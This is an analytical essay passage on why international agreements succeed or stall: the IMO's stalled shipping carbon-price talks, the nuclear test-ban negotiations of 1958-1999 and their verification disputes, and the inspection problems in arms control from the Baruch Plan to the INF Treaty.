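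By late November there were five sets of amendments, including the original text and proposals from Brazil, Liberia and Tuvalu. The Maritime Executive's *Ahead of MEPC 85, Little Change in Position* (2026) reports University College London's assessment of the speakers' positions. The formula for measuring a fuel's emissions was uncontroversial. Most states still supported the two limits, central collection of payments, and rewards for the cleanest ships. A powerful minority of states that produce energy or register many ships opposed central collection, and mainly oil-producing countries wanted a single limit tied to the fuels that were affordable and available.

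The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said that he preferred consensus to a rushed adoption that left the sides divided, and that the situation had changed over the previous 18 months. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΙΜΟ* (2026), a Greek newspaper article, connects this change with war, disrupted energy supplies and governments' greater concern for energy security. The American campaign was therefore not the only change since April 2025. But seeking consensus gave every determined opponent a veto, which MARPOL does not. Dominguez may have had little choice, because the members were split almost evenly and the supporters also lacked the two-thirds they needed.

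The talks ended on 4 December without a deal. The Straits Times' *UN shipping agency talks end without carbon price deal*, a Reuters report, says a carbon price for shipping could start in 2029 at the earliest. The committee did approve an outline for further negotiation, described in Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The outline would replace the two limits with a single limit that later splits in two, but it doesn't set the date of the split or the new targets. It would also let companies comply by investing in projects that reduce shipping emissions, and they could keep the returns. To replace the original framework with a text based on this outline, members will have to approve the text in April 2027 and adopt it in October, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*.

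### Which objections could a redraft meet?

The objection about fuel supply is a real design problem. Low-carbon fuels make up less than 1 percent of what ships burn, and the IMO's target for 2030 is at least 5 percent. If clean fuel isn't for sale, shipowners can only pay, and the framework becomes the tax that its critics describe. Lower targets in the early years would deal with this, and a trial period might too. Both ideas came up in the December talks. But clean-fuel producers have said for years that they need a firm rule before they build plants, much as DuPont needed one before it would develop substitutes for CFCs. If regulators hold off on a limit until the fuel is available, the delay may therefore be long.

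Negotiators could also have done something about natural gas. The draft bans no fuel, so the American claim that LNG and biofuels would be shut out is exaggerated. But LNG is a fossil fuel, and a falling emissions limit would make it increasingly expensive to use. A government that represents a large gas industry has an understandable reason to want the limit to fall more slowly or emissions to be counted more generously.

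The poorer countries' objections concern prices and money. Dialogue Earth found delegates who supported cleaner shipping but had no assurance that the revenue would pay for a fair transition. Guaranteed shares of the fund for countries that depend on imported food might have won some of them over, as the Multilateral Fund won over China and India in the ozone treaty. The December outline instead includes an investment option, proposed by a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq, under which the money companies invest themselves never reaches the fund. A delegate told Carbon Brief that most of this money would go to profitable projects and that small island states would benefit last. Tonga has already stated a "fundamental concern" about parts of the text. The concession to the oil producers thus made the deal worse for states that had been willing to accept one.

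The American refusal is different because it applies to any version of the charge. In the August statement, the United States rejected "any action that increases costs", and E&E News' *Trump delayed a global carbon tax* reports that in 2026 the administration asked the IMO to stop considering the framework. The administration proposes a voluntary reward scheme instead, in which LNG would qualify. This would address its complaints about fuel, but only by removing the obligation.

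The American reasons may still be sincere. The claim that even small vessels would pay millions is wrong for 2028, when the example ship would owe about a million and ships under 5,000 gross tonnage would owe nothing. But costs would rise, and an international body would collect the money without a vote in Congress. A government could reasonably object to that, and it follows directly from the part of MARPOL's design that keeps national legislatures from blocking amendments.

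Saudi Arabia's motives are harder to judge. Ships burn about 350 million tonnes of fuel oil a year, so a large oil exporter has reason to resist, and the Reuters report lists it with the United States as strongly opposed to any mandatory carbon price. Yet its group proposed the investment option, which would still require ships to do something. If Saudi Arabia accepts such a rule in 2027, its complaint about the central fund may have been genuine, but it might also have concluded that the rule had become too weak to hurt oil sales.

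### Who wanted the rule

The European Union, China, Brazil and the small island states all backed the framework, as did much of the industry that would have paid for it. Nine shipping organisations called for consistent global rules in November, according to PortNews' *COP31 fails to agree climate pact as IMO resumes shipping emissions talks* (2026), because they feared that separate regional charges would make owners pay several times for the same emissions. Container lines had also invested $150 billion in ships designed to run on green fuels, which will be a poor investment if oil stays cheaper. DuPont had similar reasons for wanting an international limit on CFCs, but in that case the United States government was pushing for the treaty.

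Some supporters also preferred no deal to a weak one. Tristan Smith, a professor at University College London, said in a comment for IMarEST, a professional body for marine engineers and scientists, that the December outcome was one sign that more ambitious negotiators thought a stronger deal was still possible and worth the delay. Island nations had asked for a flat levy on all shipping emissions and already regarded the framework as a compromise. Tuvalu is now threatening to take its case to the International Court of Justice.

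Regional charges may put more pressure on the holdouts than a court could. Since 2024, the European Union has required ships that call at its ports to buy emissions permits, and other governments could do the same without the IMO's agreement. Each new scheme would give shipowners another reason to want a single global rule. Shipowners have no vote at the IMO, but some of the states that register their ships are now resisting the fund.

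## The nuclear test bans of 1963 and 1996

A nuclear test ban doesn't raise fuel prices as carbon pricing does, but a government that stops testing may fall behind in weapons if a rival continues in secret. Verification therefore dominated the talks from the start. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a complete ban for almost five years and settled for a partial one in 1963. Governments finished negotiating a complete ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force.

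The first demands for a ban came from fear of fallout, the radioactive dust that explosions in the air scatter over great distances. In 1954 an American test a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of them died. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) recounts that President Eisenhower was personally interested in stopping the tests, but the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the weapons, wanted to continue them.

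### The Conference of Experts

Eisenhower insisted that scientists agree on a monitoring system before diplomats discussed a ban. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, first objected that technical experts could not solve a political problem, then gave way. Delegations from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva as the Conference of Experts from 1 July to 21 August 1958. They had to determine which methods could detect violations of a test ban and what network those methods would require, but their remit did not include deciding whether to have a ban.

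Herbert Scoville described the meeting in an article that the CIA later declassified. According to Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, the delegates assessed four main methods:

| Method | What it picks up | Where it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air sampling | Radioactive debris | Explosions in the air up to about 10 km | Takes days; misses deep underground tests |
| Acoustic | Pressure waves in air or water | One kiloton in the air up to at least 30 km; small blasts in the ocean from 10,000 km away | Meteors and volcanoes can look similar |
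| Electromagnetic | The radio pulse from a blast | Explosions on or above the ground | Lightning looks similar beyond 1,000 km |
| Seismic | Waves through the earth | Underground explosions | Earthquakes look similar |

(A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15.)

Underground tests were by far the hardest to identify, so they determined how many control posts the network needed. The Western delegates calculated that policing explosions down to one kiloton would take about 650 posts worldwide, while the Soviet side proposed 100. The West then suggested a threshold of five kilotons, for which it wanted 160 to 170 posts on land and the Soviets wanted 130. Shortly before the end of the talks, the Soviets accepted the Western figure. They had already made a more sensitive concession by agreeing that foreign observers could occasionally fly over Soviet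 territory in Soviet aircraft to collect air samples.

The network was supposed to recognise at least 90 percent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton blast. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of some of the remaining events, and Scoville thought this might lead to 100 inspection requests a year. Even a visit might not show whether an event had been a nuclear test. Debris from a deep underground explosion stays within a small volume of rock, so inspectors would search for fresh tunnels and abandoned equipment and might have to drill hundreds of feet for a sample.

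The experts' report was vague about who would staff the posts and who could order an inspection, but it was encouraging enough for Eisenhower to offer a one-year halt to testing. Diplomats began negotiating a treaty on 31 October.

### New data and the big hole

The experts had based their seismic estimates on a single underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. In October 1958, just before the halt began, the United States carried out several more. These tests produced weaker seismic signals than the experts had assumed, so a bomb of a given size would resemble a smaller earthquake, and smaller earthquakes are much more common. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that in the spring of 1959 James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, told the president and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that the number of earthquakes that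 would need checking each year had risen from between 20 and 100 to about 1,500.

Killian also reported that a country might be able to muffle its tests. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, and his colleagues had worked on this idea at the suggestion of Edward Teller, the best-known scientific opponent of a ban. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes the rock and sends out strong waves. If the bomb goes off in a very large cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it reaches the walls and shakes them less. Latter's calculations suggested that this could shrink the signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton explosion might look like a one-kiloton explosion. Killian stressed that this was only a theory and that digging such a large cavity would be very expensive.

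Teller's involvement made the theory look like a political manoeuvre, and the Soviet delegates treated it as one. But Hans Bethe, a leading supporter of a ban, defended the calculation in front of them. Politics is easier to detect in the argument over the seismic data. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes a second meeting of experts, in late 1959, at which the two sides fitted different formulas to records of the same explosions. With M for seismic magnitude and Y for the size of the explosion in kilotons, these were:

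American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The American and Soviet formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons but diverge for smaller explosions. For a one-kiloton test, the American formula gives 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. Because weak earthquakes greatly outnumber strong ones, this difference led the Americans to estimate that 25,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton test, while the final Soviet estimate was 3,000. The Americans had used every reading, whereas the Soviets had left out the smaller explosions and all stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, which they considered unreliable. Barth found that the scientists divided by nationality on each disputed point.

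Burr and Montford say the new American information wrongly suggested that the 1958 report had seriously understated the difficulty of detecting tests. The Americans expressed the same worries in private, which suggests the error was honest. At a 1959 meeting, Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, said that tests approaching 50 or even 100 kilotons might go unrecognised, and that most of the weapons development the United States still wanted could be done below that limit. Killian had already told the meeting that fairly simple changes would restore good detection at 10 kilotons, and that three years of research would do so at 5.

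Macmillan then proposed that if the talks had to break down, they should do so over the Soviet demand for a veto on inspections rather than over the technical problems. Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, and Quarles agreed. The two governments had a real technical doubt but planned to blame a political dispute, because that would make the Soviet Union look responsible. People who suspect a pretext usually expect the reverse, a technical excuse that hides a political motive.

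### From 20 inspections to seven

Macmillan also suggested a fixed annual quota of inspections, after Khrushchev complained to him that with some 2,000 earthquakes a year, the West could find a plausible reason to send inspectors wherever it wanted military intelligence.

A 1963 chronology in TIME shows how far apart the United States and the Soviet Union were on annual inspections. In August 1960 the United States wanted 20 and the Soviet Union offered three. In November 1961, two months after resuming tests, the Soviet government withdrew its offer and said the West wanted to send in spies. By February 1963 the Americans were asking for seven and the Soviets had returned to two or three.

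The American figure fell largely because seismology was improving. The original 20 came from a plan to sample a fifth of the unidentified events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such events a year. The table shows the chance that inspectors would visit the site of at least one secret test if they chose unidentified events at random. The last two columns use 30 events, an invented figure for how many might remain unidentified with better instruments.

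| Inspections a year | 1 secret test among 100 events | 5 secret tests among 100 | 1 secret test among 30 | 5 secret tests among 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 68% | 67% | over 99% |
| 7 | 7% | 31% | 23% | 76% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 10% | 43% |

Seven inspections for 30 doubtful events are slightly better than 20 for 100, so the United States could lower its demand in good faith. The difference between seven and three inspections also matters, at least against a country that plans a series of tests. Real inspectors would choose sites better than chance would, though they might still find nothing there.

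In 1962 the two sides came closer to agreement than they ever had, partly through a misunderstanding. Jacobson and Stein (1966), who interviewed many of the participants, describe the exchange in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*. Late that October Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, told a Soviet scientist that if Moscow again accepted a small number of inspections, the United States could probably reduce the number it required. Soon afterwards the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, told a Soviet diplomat that eight to ten might be enough. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy in December that Dean had called two to four sufficient, and offered two or three. Kennedy replied that Dean had not said this.

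Khrushchev later claimed that he had persuaded his Council of Ministers to accept three inspections on the understanding that three would secure a treaty. If so, the American reply made him look foolish at home and made a further concession harder. His account may be unreliable, because it suited him and reached Jacobson and Stein through an American journalist.

### Was the gap technical or political?

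*Arms Control and Verification* (Chayes, 2021) blames both Soviet resistance to seven inspections and instruments that could not reliably detect underground tests. Both were obstacles, but they do not explain why the talks failed over so small a difference in the number of inspections. Kennedy was privately willing to consider six, or even five, if the two sides could agree on how inspectors would work. He also accepted security precautions in principle after Khrushchev proposed Soviet aircraft, Soviet crews and covered windows, but the Soviets did not change their number.

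In his memoirs, Khrushchev gave a reason for limiting inspections that no precaution could have removed. If inspectors had come, he wrote, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." He therefore saw a military disadvantage in every inspection, a problem that returned in later talks on nuclear arsenals. He seems to have been willing to accept three inspections a year to get a treaty, but no more.

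American opponents of a test ban had objections that better seismographs could not resolve. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, argued that only an energetic test programme could achieve or maintain American superiority in all areas of nuclear weapons technology. This objection applied even if every country obeyed the ban. Jacobson and Stein seriously doubt that the Senate would have ratified the complete ban Kennedy was offering, even if the Soviets had accepted it. They also point out that the United States at first made a test ban depend on progress in other disarmament talks, and dropped that condition only after the new seismic data had raised another difficulty.

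The political scientist Nancy Gallagher's dissertation, *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990), concludes that states agree on verification when the main players at home and abroad want the treaty and believe that workable checks will not require them to give up too much. Opponents of a treaty exploit the real difficulties of verification to prevent one. Rivals tend to design checks on the assumption that the other side will either cheat or spy, which makes any system hard to agree on.

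In 1963 policy design and political will were both inadequate for a comprehensive test ban. A reliable way to identify tests from abroad would have removed the need for inspectors, and with it Khrushchev's main objection. Kennedy would probably have signed such a ban, but he would still have needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve it, and the Joint Chiefs' testimony could have prevented that.

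### The ban that needed no inspectors

The 1963 treaty avoided the inspection dispute by leaving out underground tests. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, outer space and under water, where governments thought they could detect violations from outside the violator's territory. It created no control posts or inspectors, and each country relied on its own equipment.

Senator Albert Gore proposed an atmospheric test ban in November 1958, and Eisenhower and Macmillan discussed one a few months later. American officials initially wanted fairly extensive controls to accompany it. They dropped international controls in 1961, and in August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed a full draft treaty without any. Khrushchev rejected a partial ban until the late spring of 1963. By the availability test, a workable design existed for close to two years before he accepted it.

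The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 was the most obvious change in between. The two governments had come close to nuclear war, and afterwards both wanted an agreement to reduce tension. In June 1963 Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University in Washington, which Khrushchev called the best by any president since Roosevelt. SIPRI's *Technology and politics* notes that the Soviet Union also quietly stopped objecting to American reconnaissance satellites in 1963, another sign of the same mood.

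But the two countries also had less to lose by giving up atmospheric tests. They had tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, and Jacobson and Stein report that each had less and less to learn from such tests. Khrushchev's quarrel with China gave him another reason to sign. China was preparing its first test, and the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, believed that Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate China.

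Public anger about fallout helps explain which tests the 1963 treaty covered, but not why agreement came that year, because the anger had already lasted for nine years. In 1962 the non-aligned members of the disarmament conference in Geneva, led by Brazil, called for a ban on the tests that people feared most, which were also the easiest to detect. A US government study in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

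The three governments agreed on the text in July, within weeks of Kennedy's speech, and signed it on 5 August. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the White House met their demands for further testing and better monitoring. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

The drawback of the 1963 treaty was that testing moved underground and became routine. France and China did not sign and later tested in the atmosphere. Eisenhower had predicted in 1959 that an atmospheric ban would deal with the health hazard but not with the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. Preventing that spread was Kennedy's main reason for wanting a test ban. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

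### How technical arguments delayed a complete ban

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Any seismic station could detect an explosion that large, but a dispute over how accurately stations could measure its size lasted until 1990. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, argue that American officials who wanted to continue testing deliberately prolonged the dispute.

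Estimating the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves was difficult but manageable. Hot rock under the Nevada test site absorbs seismic waves, so an explosion elsewhere produces a stronger signal than an equal one in Nevada. When the United States set off 80 kilotons in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons. Analysts knew that they had to correct for this at the Soviet site too, but from 1977 the American monitoring agency applied only about half the correction that the evidence supported. Some legal Soviet tests therefore appeared to exceed the limit, and through most of the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

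Officials also misused the margin of error. Measurements were accurate to within a factor of two, which means that 95 percent of readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defence Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 might therefore really be 300, as though a cheat could count on that error. In fact, a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1-in-40 chance of registering as 150 or lower, and about the same chance of registering as 600 or more. Combining independent kinds of seismic wave would have reduced the error further. If each kind alone is accurate to within a factor of 2, then Z kinds together are accurate to within

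F = 2^(1/√Z)

This gives a factor of about 1.6 for two kinds of wave and 1.5 for three.

President Reagan instead wanted a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and measure how fast the explosion crushes it, which indicates the explosion's size. A country can use the method abroad only if the host announces the test and lets foreigners drill beside it, so it can't find secret tests under a complete ban. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that officials who wanted to slow progress towards a test ban saw this limitation as an advantage. White House officials told *Scientific American* much the same.

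These admissions are the strongest evidence for van der Vink and Paine's argument, since the officials had little reason to invent them. Both writers had interests of their own, since van der Vink worked for a consortium of seismologists and Paine for an environmental group that had placed monitoring stations around the Soviet test site. But Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also found in 1988 that well-calibrated seismic methods would be about as accurate as CORRTEX. The administration called the office's report flawed but gave Congress no technical evidence to support this.

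The objection test gives an unusually clear result here. When critics complained about the lack of seismic data from inside the Soviet Union, members of Congress proposed 12 American seismic stations there, and the Soviets seemed willing to accept them. The White House rejected the proposal and repeated the complaint. Gallagher's study ends with the Reagan administration's announcement that a complete ban was not an American priority even if it could be verified satisfactorily.

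Van der Vink and Paine also fault the way Washington made the decision, because the institutions that judged whether a test limit was verifiable opposed further limits. Between 1976 and 1990 the United States carried out about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278.

### The complete ban of 1996

Governments stopped testing before they agreed on how to verify a ban. Protests in Kazakhstan closed the main Soviet test site, and the last Soviet test was in October 1990. Moscow declared a moratorium a year later, France joined in April 1992, and that autumn the US Congress imposed one over President Bush's objections. According to *Unfinished Business*, UNIDIR's history of the 1996 treaty, these suspensions came before the Geneva disarmament conference received its mandate to negotiate. The talks then took less than three years.

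The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions of any size anywhere. Its monitoring system resembles the one experts outlined at the 1958 conference, with stations that record seismic waves, sound in the air and sea, and radioactive particles. The planned network has 170 seismic stations, close to the number of land posts the experts recommended. Most of the system is now working. Modern instruments can detect underground explosions well below a kiloton in much of the world.

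Instead of the inspection quotas argued over earlier, the treaty lets a government that suspects a test request an on-site inspection, which needs the support of 30 of the 51 members of an Executive Council. The suspected country has no veto. A sceptical article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) points out that the requesting government must present evidence, some of it perhaps secret, and may have to pay for the preparations if the council refuses, which could discourage a justified request. Even with these drawbacks, the terms are more intrusive than Khrushchev would ever have accepted.

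The 1996 treaty has not entered into force. Its text names 44 states with nuclear reactors, all of which must ratify before it binds anyone. Britain, China and Russia wanted to ensure that India, Pakistan and Israel were included. India refused to sign and objected to being listed. Any of the 44 can block the treaty by not ratifying, whereas the Montreal Protocol required ratification by countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the substances it controlled. The requirement is a design flaw, but removing it would not by itself commit the United States or China to the treaty.

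### The Senate vote and after

President Clinton signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature. In October 1999, after hurried hearings and three days of debate, the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48. Approval required 67 votes. Most Republicans voted against the treaty. Corden lists senators' concerns, including whether the United States could keep its weapons reliable without testing them, whether other countries could cheat undetected, and whether the treaty was worth having.

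Better monitoring can address only concerns about cheating. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* reports that some opponents also believe new threats will require new weapons, which the country must test. For them, a perfectly verified ban would be worse than an imperfect one because it would be harder to escape. Senators worried mainly about reliability had a more practical concern, and the United States has since maintained its arsenal for decades without a nuclear explosion, using computer simulation and smaller experiments.

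There have been several chances to see whether the monitoring network works. After it detected a North Korean test, Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists predicted that the United States would ratify the treaty within a year, according to Ploughshares' *Bombers vs. verifiers*. The country did not, and the Senate has never voted on the treaty again.

Russia ratified the treaty in 2000, but in November 2023 President Putin signed a law withdrawing that ratification, saying Russia was matching the American position. He gave no technical reason, and Russia kept its monitoring stations running and said it would not test unless the United States did. The treaty now lacks ratification by nine of the 44 states that must ratify it before it can take effect. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed it, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not.

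In October 2025 President Trump said he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said this meant system tests without a nuclear explosion. Schneider (2025), in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*, rejects that interpretation and accuses the bureaucracy of trying to reverse the president's decision. Schneider is a former Pentagon official who favours explosive testing. By the end of 2025 no country except North Korea had announced a nuclear explosion since 1998.

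The instruction was based on a claim that Russia and China were already testing. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the CIA had concluded that both had carried out tests exceeding the American standard of zero nuclear yield. Most of the evidence is secret, and the State Department's public report of 2024 expressed only concern. Schneider argues that weapons designers can learn a good deal from explosions equivalent to less than a ton of TNT, which distant sensors may miss.

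In 1958 the experts set out to identify tests of five kilotons, thousands of times larger than those now in dispute. The standard for adequate verification has become much stricter as instruments have improved. This looks like moving from one objection to the next, which suggests a pretext, but it could also be a sincere response to advances in weapons design, since smaller experiments now yield more information. The American government could try to settle the matter by requesting inspections of the Russian and Chinese test sites, but the treaty permits them only once it is in force.

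Agreement on that looks unlikely soon. VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), a guide for negotiators, notes that by April 2026 several nuclear states were developing new kinds of weapons and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals had expired without a replacement.

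## Limits on nuclear arsenals and the price of inspection

Instruments can detect a nuclear test from another continent, but not a missile in a factory or a warhead in a storeroom. Limiting the weapons themselves therefore requires either very good spying or help from the state that owns them. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, still limited their arsenals for most of the time between 1972 and February 2026, when the last treaty expired.

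### Why two willing states may fail to agree

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that arms control is rare mainly because inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. Someone who visits a base to check for banned missiles also learns how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman consider the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because a state that means to comply can prove it by letting inspectors in.

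A deal therefore has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must make detection likely enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement). It must also reveal so little else that the inspecting state would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned (the security requirement).

In the model, state A watches state B, which could arm in secret. A can make compliance worthwhile for B if

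δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

S is what the two states save together by avoiding an arms race or a war, so it is the most that A can offer B for complying. λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that A detects one that has not yet succeeded. W − V is how much better off B would be with its new weapons than under punishment, k is the cost of trying, and δ discounts the future. The bigger and faster the gain from cheating, the higher τ must be. A few hidden bombs would change the balance of power far more under a limit of zero nuclear weapons than under a limit of 100, so a limit of zero needs closer monitoring.

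A simpler version with invented numbers shows how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose a deal is worth 10 to each state. If B cheats, it gains another 15 when nobody notices and loses the 10 when A finds out, which happens with probability τ. B has no incentive to cheat if (1 − τ) × 15 is no more than τ × 10, so τ must be at least 60 percent. But the more the inspectors see, the more A could gain by attacking B or outbuilding it. If that gain is 12 × τ, A will keep the deal as long as τ is no higher than 83 percent. If B keeps more valuable secrets near the inspected sites, the gain might be 25 × τ, and A will keep the deal only if τ is no higher than 40 percent, which is less than the 60 percent needed to deter B from cheating.

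| Worth of the deal to each state | A's gain from B's secrets | Lowest τ that deters cheating | Highest τ that is safe for B | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 × τ | 60% | 83% | yes |
| 10 | 25 × τ | 60% | 40% | no |
| 15 | 25 × τ | 50% | 60% | yes |

In the second row, both states would be better off with a deal, but neither can safely have one. The third row shows that wanting a deal more can help, because each side then has more to lose by breaking it. Satellites can also make a deal possible, because if A can reach 60 percent with its own equipment, B has no inspectors to fear. Coe and Vaynman call this a closed deal, as opposed to an open deal, which depends on inspectors or other help from B.

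The conflict is worst where the restricted activity is small, easy to disguise and close to other secrets. Plants that make bomb material are few and large, and inspectors can watch them without entering a military base. But turning that material into bombs is quick and could happen on many bases.

The model assumes that both states would rather not arm. Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic quarrels over arms control arise only because neither state can accept inspections strict enough to satisfy the other's hawks. But in 1963 the American Joint Chiefs wanted to keep testing even if every other country obeyed a ban. The theory is therefore more useful for explaining why willing governments fail to agree than for establishing whether they were willing.

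### Iraq and the years between the world wars

After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors worked to dismantle Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States could not tell that they had stopped, because Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear work before the war, and most of its biological programme came to light only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

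Inspections strict enough to settle the matter would have endangered Saddam himself. The Special Security Office both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded him, and he lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on a study by Gregory Koblentz, note that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these, and that Saddam's officials discussed the danger on tapes the Americans later captured.

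That is good evidence about Iraq's motives. American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons, but a refusal that looks like bad faith can be a response to a real defect in the inspections. Coe and Vaynman also argue that the 2003 war would not have happened without this defect. This claim is more doubtful, since the United States was already trying to bring Saddam down and might have continued after a clean inspection report.

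The evidence from the 1920s and 1930s comes largely from officials writing in private, which makes it harder to dismiss. The Washington and London naval treaties limited battleships without inspectors, because spies and newspapers could follow a ship that took years to build in the open. Armies and air forces were harder to monitor, because a civilian aircraft factory could switch to bombers and conscription gave a country trained men it could call up at short notice. France wanted inspections like those the Allies had imposed on Germany after 1918. Britain refused, in part because some of its stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", according to a 1932 Admiralty memorandum, which was tolerable only while nobody else knew. Ministers also feared that France would stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it.

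The naval limits failed in the 1930s because Germany and Japan turned against them, not because battleships had become harder to count.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

The first proposal for controlling nuclear weapons was also the most ambitious. In early 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, recommended that the United Nations control nuclear materials everywhere. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. Bernard Baruch presented a modified version to the United Nations that June, adding a provision that no country could use a veto to escape the rules. The Soviet Union responded with a plan to ban the weapons at once, which would have disarmed the United States. In December ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union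 and Poland abstained, and it was never adopted.

The design wasn't ready, because no method existed for checking such a ban inside a closed country. In 1951 a CIA study of broader arms limits noted that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviets less room to hide things but would also expose more American secrets. Better inspection would probably not have saved the plan, because the main obstacle was a lack of political will. In 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gottemoeller, in *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, writes that Soviet cooperation already looked unlikely when Baruch spoke.

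### Satellites and SALT

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at their current numbers, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused. Privately, American officials had decided that inspections of missile production were not in their interest. In the appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman report that American officials sometimes proposed inspections they would not have accepted themselves, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and be blamed.

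The Soviet Union seems to have objected to on-site inspections at least partly to protect military secrets. In 1959 it accepted them in Antarctica, where it had no such secrets.

Eight years after the failed freeze, the two countries signed a similar one, the SALT I agreement of May 1972. It relied on satellites, which by then could count missile silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers. An accompanying treaty limited missile defences.

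The satellites explain the form of the deal better than its timing. Coe and Vaynman use them to explain why the second attempt succeeded, and mention only in a footnote that a freeze in 1964 would have locked the Soviet Union into second place. By 1972 it had caught up in launchers. Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about missile defences since 1967, when President Johnson suggested limiting them and Premier Alexei Kosygin could not see how that would make anyone safer.

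The launcher limits did not stop both countries from putting several warheads on each missile, each with its own target. American critics of the next agreement, SALT II, objected that the large Soviet missiles could carry far more warheads than American ones. Senators also argued over whether the United States could detect Soviet cheating. President Carter was already struggling to win Senate votes for the treaty when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and SALT II never took effect.

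### The INF Treaty of 1987

In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit Western European capitals within minutes. NATO answered with American missiles in Europe and an offer to negotiate. The launchers could move at night and evade satellites, so a ban needed inspectors. In the first round of talks, which broke down in 1983, the Americans demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere".

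As an agreement came closer, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access, including to plants working on radar and stealth aircraft. They nicknamed the idea "Fruit Loops", because inspectors could have demanded to see a Kellogg's cereal factory. The CIA suggested having no on-site inspections.

The Americans then proposed to watch the gates of one missile factory in each country. The Soviet factory also made the SS-25, which remained legal and had the same first stage as the banned SS-20. Engineers at an American laboratory developed an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage through the missile's closed container. Inspectors could then tell which missile was leaving without learning how the SS-25 worked. Thirty inspectors lived beside the factory but did not go inside.

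Soviet leaders were changing their minds about inspection at the same time. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, warned that inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning the disorganised state of Soviet divisions. The political members outvoted him. They had concluded that the army was mostly hiding its incompetence, and that exposing it might embarrass the generals but would not help the Americans win a war.

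The scanner can't fully explain this change, because by 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev's negotiators were offering access inside the factories, which was more than the Americans wanted. Some of that may have been bluff. Gottemoeller, later the chief American negotiator of New START, gives more weight to the new American missiles in Europe, which could strike command centres in Moscow almost without warning. The treaty became possible after a new inspection method, a new Soviet leader and a new military threat had all appeared within four years, so the change test can't single out one of them as the cause.

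### Does political upheaval help?

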